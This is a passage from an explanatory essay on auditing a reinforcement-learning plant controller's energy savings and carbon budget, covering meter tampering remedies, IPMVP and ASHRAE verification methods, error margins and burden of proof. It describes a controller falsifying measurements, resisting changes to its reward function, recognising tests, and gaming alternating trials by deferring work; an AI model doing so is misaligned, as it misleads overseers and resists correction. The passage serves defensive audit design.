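The owner could prevent the campus from influencing its own rate by scoring it at 0.35 tonnes per MWh, the rate without its load. The campus would then record 350 tonnes, but if other consumers still used the new average, 27 tonnes would go uncounted. Finding out what the campus caused requires simulating the grid with and without the change in load, as Chen and colleagues did for Texas. The example factory is too small for this to matter, since its whole load would change the average by about 0.00003 tonnes per MWh.

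### Remedies for tampering

The owner could install a second meter and keep its readings out of training, so the controller gains no reward by altering them. However, the second meter stays independent only if the owner uses it sparingly. If the owner retrains the controller whenever the meters disagree, or tries ten controllers and keeps the one with the lowest second reading, that reading becomes a target too.

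A capable system might also falsify every measurement it can reach. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) uses language models to study how to decide whether a result is real when all the measurements look good. The detector can learn from trusted examples, but these come only from situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. The study concluded that detection techniques had significant room for improvement.

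Another approach is to calculate the reward from a model's estimate of the world instead of the latest reading. At the plant, a model could estimate electricity use from which machines ran and for how long. If the controller disabled the meter, the estimate would still include the running furnace, so the controller would gain nothing. Everitt and colleagues show that this can work if the reward function interprets the model's estimate correctly and the observations contain the necessary information. If the model is fitted to a meter that has always read 3% low, its estimates will also be about 3% low.

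The reward function also needs protection. Everitt and colleagues consider agents that judge future plans by their current reward function, which removes the benefit of replacing it with an easier one. If such an agent takes into account how a new function would change its later actions, it has a reason to preserve the old one. A plant controller of this kind might resist having its limit cut from 3,000 to 2,400 tonnes. An agent that plans as if its current objective will always apply has no reason to cause or prevent such a change. These results assume, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

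The simplest remedy is to deny the controller write access to the meter, the carbon feed and the reward program. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. Access limits also can't prevent the controller from influencing readings indirectly, since it has to be able to change the plant's load. And they don't restrain the owner, who may profit from a low reading.

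Limited access and a separate meter seem sufficient for a factory scheduler with a fixed list of settings. The objections are stronger for a general-purpose agent that can write code and use the company's computer systems.

### A checking procedure

The plant's owner, or preferably an outside auditor, could check the controller as follows:

1. Fix the boundary of what counts before the year starts, including fuel burned on site and work sent to contractors. Shi and Yan mention a transmission fault in July 2026 that moved about 3.8 GW of data-centre load in Virginia to on-site backup supplies. Grid meters alone would have shown that as a fall in demand.
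2. Set a baseline using a competent alternative with the same information. Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of District Cooling Energy Plant with Reinforcement Learning and MPC*, did this in simulation by giving their rule-based controller the same price data as the learned one.
3. Alternate the two controllers by day, or assign them to similar sites at random.
4. Install an independent meter that the controller can neither read nor change, and calibrate it at the start and end of the year.
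5. Reconcile the yearly total with electricity bills and fuel records.
6. Count breaches as well as averages, with the length and size of each. Twenty five-minute overloads of the plant's cable would barely change its average load for the year. The count should include periods when a backup controller took over, as Lademann and colleagues' temperature measure did.
7. Rerun the same days in simulation with the carbon feed two hours late, and again with it frozen at a low value. The controller should detect the fault and switch to its fallback.

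The controller shouldn't be able to recognise any of these tests, for the reason that Volkswagen's cars made clear.

EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, the central document of a protocol for verifying energy savings, warns that bills sometimes contain estimated readings, which the next actual reading corrects. Fuel deliveries also differ from fuel use, so the auditor has to add the opening stock to the deliveries and subtract the closing stock. If the result is 20,000 litres of diesel, the plant emitted about 54 tonnes of CO₂ that the electricity meter does not capture.

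### What alternating trials can and can't remove

Comparing this year with last year mixes the controller's effect with changes in weather, orders and equipment. Alternating between the two controllers daily exposes both to similar conditions, including changes in the instruments. Luo and colleagues, for example, found a large jump in chiller temperature readings after a recalibration. In a before-and-after comparison, such a jump could look like a change in performance, but with daily alternation it affects both controllers about equally.

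The learned controller can still influence the comparison by leaving work for the old controller. The plant used about 27.4 MWh a day at its old pace. Suppose the learned controller postpones 5 MWh of work until the next day, when the old controller runs the plant. The meter records 22.4 MWh on the first day and 32.4 MWh on the second, an apparent saving of 31%, although total use hasn't changed. A reward for low daily use would favour this behaviour.

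Leaving out the hours after each handover, as Luo and colleagues did, reduces the effect of leftover cold water but wouldn't remove a backlog of orders. If the plant's controllers alternated by week, the same 5 MWh would look like a saving of only about 5%. But longer blocks give fewer comparisons, and the weather may differ more from one block to the next. The auditor should therefore also record unfinished orders and stored heat at every handover. Comparing separate sites avoids handovers, but no two factories are identical, so a fair comparison needs several sites or a later swap of controllers.

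### How engineers verify energy savings

No meter can record electricity that a plant didn't use. The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), published by the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO), therefore defines savings by a comparison:

savings = baseline energy − energy in the reporting period ± adjustments

Routine adjustments cover things that normally vary, such as weather and output, while non-routine adjustments cover unexpected changes, such as an extra shift. Suppose a plant needs 2,000 MWh a year for heating and lighting and 0.8 MWh for each product. In the baseline year it made 10,000 products and used 10,000 MWh. This year it made 9,000 and used 7,375 MWh. The adjusted baseline is 2,000 + 0.8 × 9,000 = 9,200 MWh, so the saving is 1,825 MWh. The other 800 MWh of the drop in energy use came from making fewer products.

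The protocol offers four ways to measure:

| Option | Method | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Measure the key quantities for one piece of equipment and estimate the rest | Measure a furnace's power and estimate its hours |
| B | Measure everything needed to calculate that equipment's energy use | Put a separate meter on the furnace |
| C | Use the meter for the whole site | Use the plant's main electricity meter |
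| D | Use a simulation calibrated to real data | Model a new plant that has no earlier records |

Estimating a furnace's hours under Option A would be a poor choice here, because changing those hours is the controller's main job. Option B could miss work that the controller moves to other machines. Option C best suits a budget for the whole plant, though it doesn't cover fuel unless the auditor adds it.

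For changes that operators can easily reverse, such as new control software, the protocol also allows an on/off test, which compares adjacent periods with and without the change. The periods must cover the normal range of operation, so the test may need repeating in different seasons. The protocol doesn't accept savings assumed for later years based on an earlier test. This rule makes sense for a controller that retrains every day, because the policy tested in spring may not be the one running in autumn. EVO also requires a measurement plan that states which edition of the protocol it follows, such as the 2022 edition.

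ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, addresses similar topics in its Guideline 14. ASHRAE (2023) describes three approaches: isolating the equipment, using whole-building data, or calibrating a simulation. It also gives procedures for calculating uncertainty. ASHRAE (2025) has since amended the 2023 edition.

### How much error the methods tolerate

According to EVO, savings usually have to exceed 10% of baseline energy to stand out from unexplained variation in monthly bills. Hourly data can reveal smaller savings. The 9% that DeepMind's controller saved at one site could easily have gone undetected in monthly bills.

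Analysts also test how well the baseline model fits past data. LBNL (2019), guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, suggests that the model should explain more than 70% of the variation in energy use. It also suggests a limit of 25% on the CV(RMSE), which is the typical size of the model's errors divided by average use. The normalised mean bias error shows whether the model tends to predict too high or too low.

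The plant's baseline use averages 833 MWh a month, so a model at the 25% limit would typically be off by 208 MWh a month. If the monthly errors are independent, they combine to about 720 MWh over a year. If output is unchanged, the plant would save 2,625 MWh, and the error would be 27% of that saving.

That would be acceptable under the 2014 edition of Guideline 14, which allowed an uncertainty of up to 50% of the savings at 68% confidence. For the plant, 50% is about 1,310 MWh, or 525 tonnes of CO2. An auditor could therefore accept a reported saving of 1,050 tonnes when the 68% confidence interval ran from 525 to 1,575 tonnes.

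Most of this uncertainty concerns what the plant would have used without the controller. The owner needs that baseline to judge the controller, but not to check whether the plant stayed within its fixed budget of 3,000 tonnes. Meter bias matters far more for the budget check. If the meter reads 3% low in both years, it understates the saving by about 3%, or 32 tonnes, which hardly affects a verdict on the controller. It also understates the year's total by about 91 tonnes, which can make a plant that exceeded its limit appear to have met it.

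The IPMVP treats the utility's meter as 100% accurate because its readings determine what the customer pays. This is reasonable for settling a financial contract. Using the same rule for a carbon budget would mean assuming, by convention, that the readings have no bias.

### A plant that reports 2,950 tonnes

Suppose the plant reports 2,950 tonnes against its budget of 3,000, and its meter may read up to 3% low. In the worst case, the true figure is

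2,950 / 0.97 ≈ 3,041 tonnes

The plant may have met its budget, but the reading doesn't prove that it did. A bias of 1.7% would be enough to put it over budget. If every bias from 0 to 3% were equally likely, the chance of a breach would be about 44%.

The plant would have to report 2,910 tonnes or less to show compliance, the same stopping point as in the earlier example of a meter that reads 3% low.

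This assumes that the carbon figure is right and that the count includes every source. Random error barely matters over a year. Even with the very noisy hourly readings in the earlier example, allowing for noise at 95% confidence would lower the threshold only to about 2,900. If the carbon figure might also be 2% too low, the threshold would fall to about 2,850.

Better evidence could also settle whether the plant met its budget, without any further cut in emissions. If calibration showed that the meter read no more than 1% low throughout the year, the true total would be at most 2,980 tonnes, and the plant would have met its budget. The auditor would need tests from both ends of the year, the repair log and the independent meter's readings, because a single test in December wouldn't show whether the meter had drifted or been repaired since January. If the 20,000 litres of diesel turned up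 in the fuel records, they would put the plant over the limit, at 3,004 tonnes, even with a perfect meter.

The regulator should decide in advance whether it must prove a breach or the plant must prove compliance. If the limit is 3,000 tonnes and the meter could read 3% high or low, proving a breach would require a reading above 3,090 tonnes, and proving compliance would require one of 2,910 or less. Any reading in between would prove neither. The IPMVP asks for conservative judgements so that nobody overstates savings, and the same principle would put the burden of proof on the plant.
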